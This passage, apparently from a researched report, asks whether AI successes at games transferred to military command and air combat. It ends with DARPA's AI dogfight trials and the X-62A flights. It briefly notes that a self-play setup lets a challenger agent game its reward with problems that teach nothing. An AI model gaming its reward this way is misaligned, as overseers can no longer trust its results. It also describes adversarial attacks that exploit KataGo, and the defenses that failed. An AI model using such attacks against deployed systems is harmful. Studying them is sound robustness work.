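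The main technical reasons to doubt that success at Go would transfer to war were that Go has perfect information and is easy to simulate. Nobody has an exact simulator of a war, and a program trained on an inaccurate one will learn strategies that suit the simulator rather than the real war. Go is also deterministic, since a stone goes exactly where the player puts it, whereas in war an order to advance may arrive late or a bridge may be down.

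AI was already making progress on the problem of hidden information. In early 2017 a program beat some of the world's best poker players over three weeks, in a game where players bluff and cannot see their opponents' cards. *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (Ilachinski, 2017) lists this result among the breakthroughs since AlphaGo. Hidden information was therefore not a permanent barrier. But poker, like chess and Go, has fixed rules and is easy to simulate, so the problem of building a realistic simulation of war for AI to practice in remained.

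Chinese researchers later drew similar distinctions. Yin, Zhao and colleagues compared Go, poker and StarCraft with military wargames in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (2023). They wrote that wargames have unequal sides, a more realistic role for chance and high-risk decisions. They considered these differences a reason to study wargames, which are still much simpler than wars.

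Ilachinski wrote for American defense officials while at CNA, a research organization that works for the US military. He thought the main lesson of AlphaGo was that the same learning method could match or beat humans "at anything easier than Go," which he believed covered a vast number of problems. He limited the claim to well-defined tasks with plenty of training data.

That limit matters a great deal because problems don't fall on a single scale of difficulty. Go is harder than driving a truck convoy when measured by the number of possible positions, but the convoy is harder in other ways, since it has to cope with mud, civilians and map-reading errors.

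Ilachinski also warned that AlphaGo's programmers did not know the rules by which it chose its moves, and that military systems built in the same way would sometimes behave unpredictably. He was less careful about the pace of progress, writing that most AI experts had expected a computer victory over a high-ranking Go player to take another 15 to 20 years. Silver and Hassabis had said at least ten, and Quartz reported that in 2014 people expected to wait another decade. AlphaGo clearly won earlier than expected, but none of these sources cited a survey that would show how much earlier.

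JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, also warned about reliability after the Pentagon asked it to explain recent advances in AI. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the group accepted that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had surpassed people at Go. Its main concern was engineering, because deep learning was weak on reliability, accountability and the ability to verify what a system would do, and it failed in ways engineers had little intuition for. AlphaGo's collapse in the fourth game had been a small, public example of such a failure.

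JASON, the Pentagon's scientific advisers, also saw "no present signs" of a revolution in artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do any intellectual task a person can, and thought the techniques behind the recent successes might advance it only modestly. That forecast now looks wrong. ChatGPT and later models are also deep neural networks, and general-purpose models can write software and prove theorems. A PLA strategist who expected in January 2017 that AI would spread quickly beyond games was closer to the truth on this point than JASON, though not necessarily for good reasons.

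### The American response to Go

In its *Draft Final Report* (2021), the NSCAI wrote that breakthroughs such as the Go victory had "shocked other nations into action" without producing "the same response" in the United States. The final version kept the sentence almost unchanged. The footnote cites only DeepMind's page about the match, which is not evidence that the match shocked any government.

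The commission was right that the United States had nothing like China's 2017 plan, if "the same response" means a national plan with large industrial targets. But the White House did announce a series of AI workshops and an interagency working group in May 2016, two months after the match. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) describes what followed, including a workshop on safety and control and an October report that recommended research on longer-term AI capabilities. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called the result very promising.

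There is no sign that the match caused any of this. American defense officials may have been less shocked because the Pentagon had announced the Third Offset, a plan that relied on AI, 16 months before AlphaGo played Lee.

The commission had a reason to stress the contrast, since a story about rivals who recognized AI's importance first supports a request for money. In the same passage, its members complained that Americans had not considered how much public money the competition would require. Work, the commission's vice chair, and Matheny, a member, had both cited chess in 2015 when arguing for human-machine teams. They now endorsed a report that used Go to argue for urgency.

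### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

Two professors who advised the Chinese government on its AI plan told the New York Times in 2017 that AlphaGo had been a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. This is the best evidence of how Chinese officials reacted. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites the account, as does Quartz, which adds that the newspaper did not name the professors. The claim appears in many places, but they all repeat the same interview report. Kai-Fu Lee, who used the same phrase, offers an informed opinion but not a view from inside the government.

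The professors had advised on the plan, so they were well placed to know where it came from. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in July 2017. It was ambitious, with a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) in annual output for the core AI industry by 2030 and a 2020 target that alone implied roughly tenfold growth in three years. But people who help write a plan may also prefer a dramatic account of its origins, and American readers immediately understand a comparison to Sputnik.

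Ding warns against treating the 2017 plan as the beginning of China's AI policy. Together with Kania, he gives the dates of several earlier steps:

| Date | Chinese policy | Time from the match against Lee |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025, which covered robotics and smart manufacturing | 10 months before |
| April 2016 | Five-year plan for the robotics industry | 1 month after |
| May 2016 | Three-year plan for AI under the "Internet Plus" program | 2 months after |
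| July 2016 | List of 15 national science megaprojects, without a separate one for AI | 4 months after |
| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" added as a 16th megaproject | 11 months after |
| June 2017 | $5 billion AI fund announced by the city of Tianjin | 15 months after |
| July 2017 | State Council's national AI plan | 16 months after |

The Go match alone does not explain several of these steps. The head of Baidu, the Chinese search company, was already asking for a national "China Brain" project in 2015, and Chinese researchers had been publishing more deep learning papers than Americans since 2014. The May 2016 plan came after the match, but four government bodies issued it jointly and were probably working on it before March. The White House workshops were announced that same month, so the timing alone doesn't show that the plan was a reaction to AlphaGo. Cities and companies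 were also making their own plans, and Ding judged that the main motive for all this activity was economic growth.

If Chinese officials reconsidered their strategy immediately after the AlphaGo match, it is odd that they left AI off their list of national megaprojects four months later. But they may have settled the list before the match, in which case the omission shows very little. They added AI in February 2017, which could have been a delayed reaction to AlphaGo or a reaction to American policy. The Obama administration had published three reports on AI in the meantime, and Chinese officials follow American AI strategy closely.

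China was already investing in AI, and AlphaGo probably helped raise it from one industrial priority among many to a national goal with its own plan. Ding similarly calls the match "one turning point" and traces the plan's main elements to earlier programs.

If documents show that a policy existed before the match, AlphaGo did not cause it. Documents can also show who mentioned the match, when, and what they thought it meant, but not what the State Council would have done if Lee Sedol had won. The published record is also selective, because officers who found the match irrelevant had little reason to write about it, and Chinese officials rarely publish their disagreements. For the claim that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment," the most useful documents would be drafts of the "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" proposal from before March 2016. If those drafts show that the Chinese Academy of Engineering,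 which wrote the proposal, was already asking for a megaproject, AlphaGo can at most have helped the proposal win approval.

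## Later tests of what the game results implied

AlphaGo's collapse in the fourth game against Lee Sedol might have been a rare accident or a symptom of a lasting weakness. Six years later, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program they trained that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to most amateurs.

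### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo learned through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo and had it learn only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

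The attacker's first trick was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that KataGo chose each move without exploring how play might continue. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

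Training against the patched program produced a far more serious attack. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Extra search helped KataGo only partly. With 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97% of 1,000 games. With 10 million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

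People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training, and KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others.

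| Defense | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Studying known attacks | KataGo played some training games from positions taken from ring attacks | A new ring attack won 56% of games, even at 65,536 search steps |
| Repeated attack and defense | Attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds | A new attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
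| A different neural network | The researchers trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a design from image recognition | Ring attacks still worked |

The defended programs learned to stop the attacks they had faced, but failed again when the ring or the stones inside it changed slightly. Humans find the variations no harder to handle than the original. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of neural network as the cause. They suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions those copies never create, but they did not test that explanation directly.

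Whether KataGo is still "superhuman" depends partly on the definition. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, argues that no Go program is, because strong human players can beat the best of them. KataGo is far stronger than any person against opponents who play normally, but an enemy in war has every reason not to. Ilachinski concluded from AlphaGo that the same method could match humans at anything easier than Go, which was a claim about typical performance. JASON's worry about reliability has held up much better than its forecast about general intelligence.

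An enemy may not have a copy of the system to practice on, which would make an attack harder. The automated attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. But Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack, beat Leela Zero too. So an enemy might find a weakness in a public system and use it against a secret one built similarly.

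Wang and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might produce more robust programs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this on the fighting game Street Fighter. Most programs trained that way were harder to exploit than one trained as a single player, but an attacker eventually learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

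*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested another kind of interference, in which an adversary removed some of a trained program's legal moves in small poker variants and other games. Well-chosen removals did more damage than random ones, and further training did not repair it. Ordinary poker doesn't allow this, but armies try to do something similar when they blow up bridges or jam radios. The largest poker game tested had only 5,531 states, so the result may not apply to larger systems.

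### StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

Unlike Go, the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide information from players, and in 2019 AI systems reached a very high level in both. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight over a map, and each team sees only the area near its own units. The developers limited each contest differently.

| System | View of the game | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
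| AlphaStar, December 2018 | All visible parts of the map at once | One map and one of the game's three races | Beat two professionals, 5–0 each |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | One screen at a time | About half as much training | Lost a live game to one of the same professionals |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Everything its team could see, at once | 17 of 117 characters, some items removed | Beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 |
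| AlphaStar, October 2019 | One screen at a time | All three races, four maps, tighter limit on speed | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |

The biggest argument over the first AlphaStar matches was about speed. AlphaStar averaged 280 actions a minute, against 390 and 678 for its opponents, according to the gaming site report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*. These averages, which made the contest look fair, don't show how fast each side acted in a fight. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that professionals reached their highest rates by repeating simple commands, while AlphaStar's bursts came in battle and were perfectly accurate. On 14 occasions, it exceeded 400 actions a minute in combat for five seconds at a time. Korzekwa could not confidently find any human going faster than 400 to 450, and concluded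 that AlphaStar probably won through speed.

DeepMind limited the October version to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found in a simplified experiment that raising the limit made the system slightly worse, perhaps because it spent its training on fine control of units instead of strategy. A professional player also approved the conditions. The later result is therefore much better evidence of strategic skill, but it is weaker than beating a champion, because more than a hundred of the about 90,000 ranked players on the European server were still rated higher.

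DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had reached the top league "without any game restrictions." This described the rules fairly, but the game's publisher had changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test. DeepMind had AlphaStar play only on the four maps that had stayed in use instead of retraining it. Human players could also choose to play on just four maps, so this gave AlphaStar no obvious advantage, but the test did not show how well it would have played on unfamiliar maps.

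AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how easily someone could exploit it over repeated games. By contrast, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes four days in which anyone could challenge OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it. OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, but even without them the figure is 99%. This is good evidence that casual opponents could not easily find a weakness, but finding one can take much longer than four days. KataGo had been in public use for about three years before anyone found the ring attack.

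A report on work at the US Army Research Laboratory in fiscal year 2020 cited the victories in Dota 2 and StarCraft II as a sign that similar AI could contribute to command and control. It described the games as "relatively unstructured." Both games are less structured than Go, but each still has a fixed list of possible actions and an undisputed winner. Human programmers had also written the rules OpenAI Five used to buy equipment, so the system did not make every decision itself.

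In Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, seven players negotiate before they move, making and breaking agreements. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero, which combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning, played 40 games in an online league. It sent about 130 messages a game and scored more than twice the human average, according to Meta. A later evaluation, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), confirmed that Cicero won most of its games but found that people were still better at communication and persuasion. Much of Cicero's success may therefore have come from choosing good moves rather than from negotiating well.

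Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Military researchers to use gaming concepts and artificial intelligence* that DARPA chose the same game, Diplomacy, for SHADE, a research program on negotiation among parties who may deceive each other. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) quotes the program's stated aim, to "inform and improve key elements of the diplomatic process." DARPA could fund this research without believing that a winning program could handle a real crisis. Real diplomats often want agreements that leave both sides better off, whereas Diplomacy players compete for the same territory.

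### Human-machine teams after 2005

When two amateurs won the freestyle tournament in 2005, the best chess programs were only somewhat stronger than the best grandmasters and still made mistakes that a careful person could correct. The following year Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself, won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

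As chess engines improved, people could add less to their play. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points. To match the best engine, an amateur using one rated 400 points lower would have to close that gap by spotting the weaker engine's errors, which even grandmasters now struggle to do. Matheny's 2015 claim that a mediocre player with a mediocre computer could beat any top chess computer is therefore wrong today, and was probably wrong when he made it.

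Robert Work's narrower point, that the amateurs had used their computers unusually well, still holds for 2005. People and engines also still play as teams in correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days before each move. Most top-level games there now end in draws. This shows that a person with an engine can avoid losing, but it doesn't show that the person contributed anything.

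Experiments outside chess have measured the human contribution more directly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in units of standard deviation, using a measure called Hedges' g.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | +0.64 |
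| Pair against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| Same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

Human-AI pairs usually beat people working alone, but on average they did worse than the better partner would have done alone. In one set of experiments, an AI working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for the pair. In identifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and the pair reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

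Other ways of combining people and AI may work better. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, much as Work proposed. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was slightly positive, but three experiments are too few to be sure. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and AI made different kinds of errors that tended to cancel out.

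For a military, the choice also depends on who has the authority to act. Vaccaro and colleagues note that when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it can be useful to compare human-AI pairs with a human alone, and pairs did well in that comparison. A commander who orders a strike has the legal authority to do so and can be held accountable afterwards. If a machine acts alone, its higher accuracy does not settle who is responsible for a mistake. *Alexa, Write my OPORD*, an article from the American naval policy center CIMSEC, calls on military thinkers to work out how human judgment and accountability should fit with machine learning. Formally keeping a person in charge is not enough, because someone who approves every suggestion is accountable but has little control.

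The attacks on KataGo also support an argument for human-machine teams that average scores don't reflect. An amateur who would lose every normal game against KataGo can see that a ring of stones is in danger when KataGo does not. But a supervisor who overruled KataGo whenever its moves looked strange would usually make its play worse. To be useful, the supervisor would need to know which failures to look for, and nobody knew to look for this one until 2022.

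### Where the game-playing methods reappeared

In 2019, Berner and colleagues hypothesized that their methods could solve any contest between two opposed teams that computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) provide some support in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is an online war game in which players cannot see most of the map. Their program trained through self-play for seven days on four graphics chips, without learning from any human games. It then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings over two months.

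The program could learn this way because a single chip can simulate more than 40 million turns of Generals.io per second. Even then, a new program almost never found the enemy's base by chance, so the researchers started the two bases close together and gradually moved them apart. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings self-play closer to military use and warns that a drone trained this way can become too specialized against one opponent. It describes one remedy, taken from AlphaStar, of practicing more often against the hardest past opponents. But drone flight is much easier to simulate than a military campaign because it follows known physics.

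Reasoning models are still trained with reinforcement learning, but mostly without an opponent. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on math and coding problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarding correct answers as AlphaGo was rewarded for winning. AlphaProof is closer to AlphaGo. Its neural network suggests steps in a proof, a search explores them, and the proof checker Lean checks whether the argument is valid, as it did for the Navier–Stokes proof in 2026. Like AlphaGo, these systems have a reliable way to tell success from failure, which a staff officer choosing between two campaign plans doesn't have.

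Even with automatic checks, self-play can fail outside games. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyzes a setup in which one AI agent, the challenger, invents software problems and another, the solver, tries to fix them. The challenger earns the most for problems that the solver rarely fixes, but loses points if all eight attempts fail. If the solver had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, all eight would fail about 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power), so the challenger does better with somewhat easier problems. But a clever challenger can reach the right difficulty with problems that teach the solver nothing useful. In Go, an opponent can make the game harder only by playing better or by finding a real weakness.

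The trained systems transferred much less well than the methods. OpenAI switched to a newer version of Dota 2 eight days before OpenAI Five's match against the champions, and had to adapt the system and keep training it. Over ten months, OpenAI made more than twenty adaptations to handle changes in the game and in its own software. When it later trained a new copy from scratch on the final version, the copy beat the original in more than 98% of games. An army that fielded such a system would face the same choice between adapting and retraining each time an enemy changed its weapons or tactics.

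A single trained language model, by contrast, can do many kinds of work. Silver and Hassabis were largely right in 2016 that parts of AlphaGo's method would be useful elsewhere, but language models get most of their general ability from learning to predict text, which the Go match did not demonstrate.

Much less evidence supports the idea, popular with some PLA strategists, that skill at Go is itself a form of skill at command. DeepMind had to train new networks even for chess. If a language model plans operations well, that won't show that the strategists were right about AlphaGo, because it will be evidence only about language models.

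## From a simulated dogfight to real fighter jets

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether the methods that had won at Go and StarCraft could teach a program to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. It chose the task, the rules and the human opponent, and broadcast the final.

### How the contest worked

The trials were a low-risk first step for a larger DARPA program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which planned to move AI agents from simulators to full-size jets. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They work at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator, wrote practice opponents and evaluated the entries. The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. The eight teams DARPA picked included Lockheed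 Martin, a large defense company, and Heron Systems, which had 30 employees.

- In November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought APL's. The easiest, "Zombie," flew straight ahead like a cruise missile, while the hardest had learned through self-play. At the first trial, many of the teams' agents flew into the ground or forgot about the enemy, the program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot*. By January they were making recognizable fighter maneuvers.
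- In May 2020, the teams fought each other in an online round that DARPA added when the pandemic delayed the final.
- From August 18 to 20, 2020, the teams met APL's agents, then each other, and the top four entered a knockout. Heron beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4.

Heron's agent, Falco, then won all five fights against "Banger," an F-16 instructor pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the jet. Heron had trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's report on the final, *DARPA*. AlphaStar had learned StarCraft in a similar league.

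### How the rules shaped the score

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), most of whom built Lockheed Martin's agent, set out the exact rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The agents had perfect information, meaning the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft with no sensor error. APL designed Banger's headset to show matching information, but he had to read it from a display, while the agent received it as numbers.

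In the simulated dogfight, an aircraft did damage without firing a gun, whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone extending from the attacker's nose. The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. The cone was only about 17 feet across at 500 feet and 105 feet across at 3,000 feet, so the rule rewarded very steady aim. The damage was also instant, whereas real shells take time to reach a moving target.

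Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, said that when Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent flew at each other nose to nose, Falco won by keeping its opponent in the cone for fractions of a second longer. Smooth control seems to have mattered more than speed, since Bell said Falco changed its controls only about 10 times a second, while many rivals seemed to do so 50 times. Banger, by contrast, thought Falco could adjust "on a nanosecond level."

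The simulator also left out two training safety rules, which forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot from nearly head-on. Falco did both, and often hit Banger on the first pass. According to the former F-16 pilot C.W. Lemoine in The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020), Banger mostly followed the standard plan of maneuvering for a shot from behind, even when he had a head-on shot. Part of the 5–0 score therefore reflects peacetime habits. Those habits would put a pilot at a disadvantage in a real fight too, although the 500-foot rule also protects pilots from the debris of an aircraft they have just shot down.

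Banger flew from a chair with replica controls, without the crushing forces of hard turns but also without the physical sensations that pilots use to judge what the jet is doing. Lemoine pointed out that fighter pilots don't practice dogfighting in simulators, so an experienced gamer might have been better prepared.

A rule against the agent learning during the final helped Banger, who could change tactics between fights. In the fifth, he dived toward the minimum altitude, below which a pilot loses. Heron's agents had flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, but Heron had fixed the problem. Banger survived longer but still lost.

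Some of these simplifications were necessary. The agents still flew into the ground, so testing them against a person in a real jet would have been reckless. Bell said that data for teaching an agent when to pull a trigger were "really sparse." One-against-one gunfights were also a reasonable place to start, because pilots learn them before more complicated missions. Perfect information was more of a convenience. Pope and colleagues planned to add imperfect information as one of their next steps, and DARPA could have run a second match with noisy sensors to see how much the score changed. Leaving out the safety rules was deliberate, because Javorsek wanted to see tactics that the Air Force considers too risky to practice.

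Five fights against one pilot are also a small sample. An agent that won only 55% of such fights would have about a 5% chance of winning five in a row. But Lockheed Martin's agent, which had just lost heavily to Falco, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's elite F-16 instructor course 5–0. Since even the second-best agent could beat an expert under these rules, Falco probably wasn't just lucky.

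### How people interpreted the result

Before the final, Javorsek said that whoever won, the contest was "all about increasing trust in AI." Afterwards he said he would count it a success if it had convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions. His colleague Tim Grayson called it the beginning of "human-machine symbiosis."

Defense Secretary Mark Esper was bolder in September, when he spoke of a "resounding victory" that showed algorithms could "out-perform humans in virtual dogfights" (The Next Web, 2020). But he too said the military's AI would support human decision-makers, not replace them.

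Headlines focused on the score. The Center for Public Integrity used the headline "Machine beats man." Trevithick (2020) used *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, but added that live flight tests might turn out differently.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who ran a Duke University laboratory on humans and autonomy, called the event "totally AI theater." She suspected that DARPA had picked dogfighting because it was cool and fairly easy to program. DARPA's Grayson had partly admitted that it was easy to program, calling it "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well." Cummings still thought the work was worth doing and wanted harder tests. In FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*, the data scientist Ian McCulloh called her description an "oversimplification" and expected the win to encourage more research.

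Other pilots were less dismissive. A Navy squadron commander wrote in TWZ's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that the result impressed him but hadn't made him look for a new job. Banger said it would show "a lack of integrity" to deny that he trusted the AI's fine control and ability to get kills. He also said computers could now out-think and out-react people "in a precise, pristine environment."

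Banger gave the most useful of these judgments, specifying what the agent could be trusted with and under what conditions. A demonstration meant to increase trust can succeed even if the system doesn't deserve it. To address this problem, ACE set out to measure and calibrate pilots' trust as well as increase it, using jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses.

DeMay and colleagues at APL were more enthusiastic. They wrote that the trials had shown AI agents "could surpass the performance of human experts," and mentioned the "unrealistic characteristics" only in their conclusion. APL was not a neutral judge, because it had helped run the contest and had a role in the follow-on program.

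### The X-62A flights

In December 2022, 28 months after the final, AI agents flew a real fighter. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several days of flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and to let software fly it. The agents came from APL and three companies, including Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021.

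The agents fought simulated enemies with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was ready to take over. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, but it skipped that stage and saved a year or more. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who then ran ACE, reported no major problems but noted "some differences" from the simulations.

By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights, and that month the X-62A faced a human-piloted F-16. The two jets started with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*. Two pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to.

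The agents now had to follow safety rules, which engineers wrote into the software and sometimes revised within a day. The X-62A never violated the norms that human pilots follow, according to a DARPA video that Breaking Defense described. In 2020, agents had won partly by ignoring such norms. The real jet may therefore have fought without the close passes that had been so effective against Banger. These limits make the 2023 test a better guide to how the Air Force might use AI alongside its own pilots, but they also make the 5–0 score from 2020 weak evidence of how the 2023 test went.

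DARPA did not reveal the engagement until April 2024, and officials refused to give the win-loss ratio, citing "national security reasons." Hefron said that asking who won didn't "necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). The secrecy about the score is weak evidence of who won, because the Air Force had good reason to hide either result. A loss would be embarrassing and reveal a weakness, while a win would show rivals how good the system was.

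The best public clue came from Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, who flew in the X-62A in May 2024 while an AI controlled it. Kendall rated its dogfighting as roughly equal to that of very experienced pilots, according to Sandboxx's *The Air Force's dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*. He was hardly neutral, since the service he led was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed aircraft. Even so, his estimate was far more modest than the 5–0 result in simulation.

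### Autonomous combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which has a test pilot among its authors, reports that the X-62A still had no real-world sensors and had not yet dealt with contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat.

The Air Force has since worked on the sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept other aircraft 27 times over eight flights. This is the clearest public progress on the perfect-information problem, because the agent had to work from what a sensor could detect. But its target was a T-38 trainer, and intercepting one is much easier than fighting an opponent who is trying to win. The next upgrade will add a radar.

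In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had also flown an F-16 from the standard fleet. Engineers had added a kit that operates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. The X-62A is one of a kind, so converting ordinary F-16s will allow many more tests. By September, AI systems were "routinely" flying mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

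The Air Force is also buying drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with its crewed fighters. In 2026 it awarded production contracts for two models, and it plans to have more than 150 of the drones by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls them "semi-autonomous." Six companies, including Shield AI and Lockheed Martin, can compete to supply the software that flies them.

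These purchases show that the Air Force has confidence in the idea, but they aren't evidence that AI can already win an air battle. The software contracts also commit the Air Force to less than the announcement's tone suggests. It will pay the full license fee only if the software proves useful to its operators, and it doesn't plan to choose a main supplier until 2027.

### Checking the claims made in 2020

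| Claim or plan in 2020 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI agent can beat an expert pilot under the trial's rules | Correct. Two agents did so, 5–0 each |
| A drone will dogfight a crewed fighter in 2021 (Air Force Research Laboratory) | Missed. The first AI-human dogfight in the air came in September 2023, with pilots aboard both jets |
| Live one-against-one dogfights in early 2023 (DARPA) | About six months late |
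| A real-world competition with full-size jets in 2024 (Esper) | The jets met in 2023, a year early, but no score is public |
| Live two-against-one and two-against-two dogfights by the end of 2023 (DARPA) | Apparently missed. In August 2026 the program was still moving from single aircraft toward groups |
| Ten years before the systems are ready to fly a real F-16 (Javorsek) | Too slow for test flights, which began in 28 months. Still open for combat |
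| Probably decades before AI replaces pilots (The Aviationist) | Still open |

The schedule for DARPA's live dogfights, which Breaking Defense reported in 2020, was accurate to within months for a single aircraft, a good result for a military technology program. Some forecasts were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so neither hype from officials nor underestimation by skeptics accounts for all the errors. Javorsek's ten-year estimate is hard to score because The Aviationist paraphrased it without explaining what "ready" meant. If he meant ready for combat without a safety pilot, his estimate runs to 2030.

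The narrowest transfer claim, that agents trained in simulation could fly and dogfight in a real jet, was correct, though engineers had to add safety rules and adjust the software. The Go match produced no evidence this strong of transfer to military command, since a military campaign is much harder to simulate than flight.

Javorsek also hoped to scale the algorithms up to "more complex campaign levels," with many aircraft. There is little public evidence that this has happened yet. Modern air combat mostly happens beyond visual range, where pilots use radar and missiles against aircraft they can't see, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). The survey also found that researchers most often trained AI to dogfight. Javorsek conceded in 2020 that dogfights were "probably less likely in the future," but considered them a gateway to harder missions.

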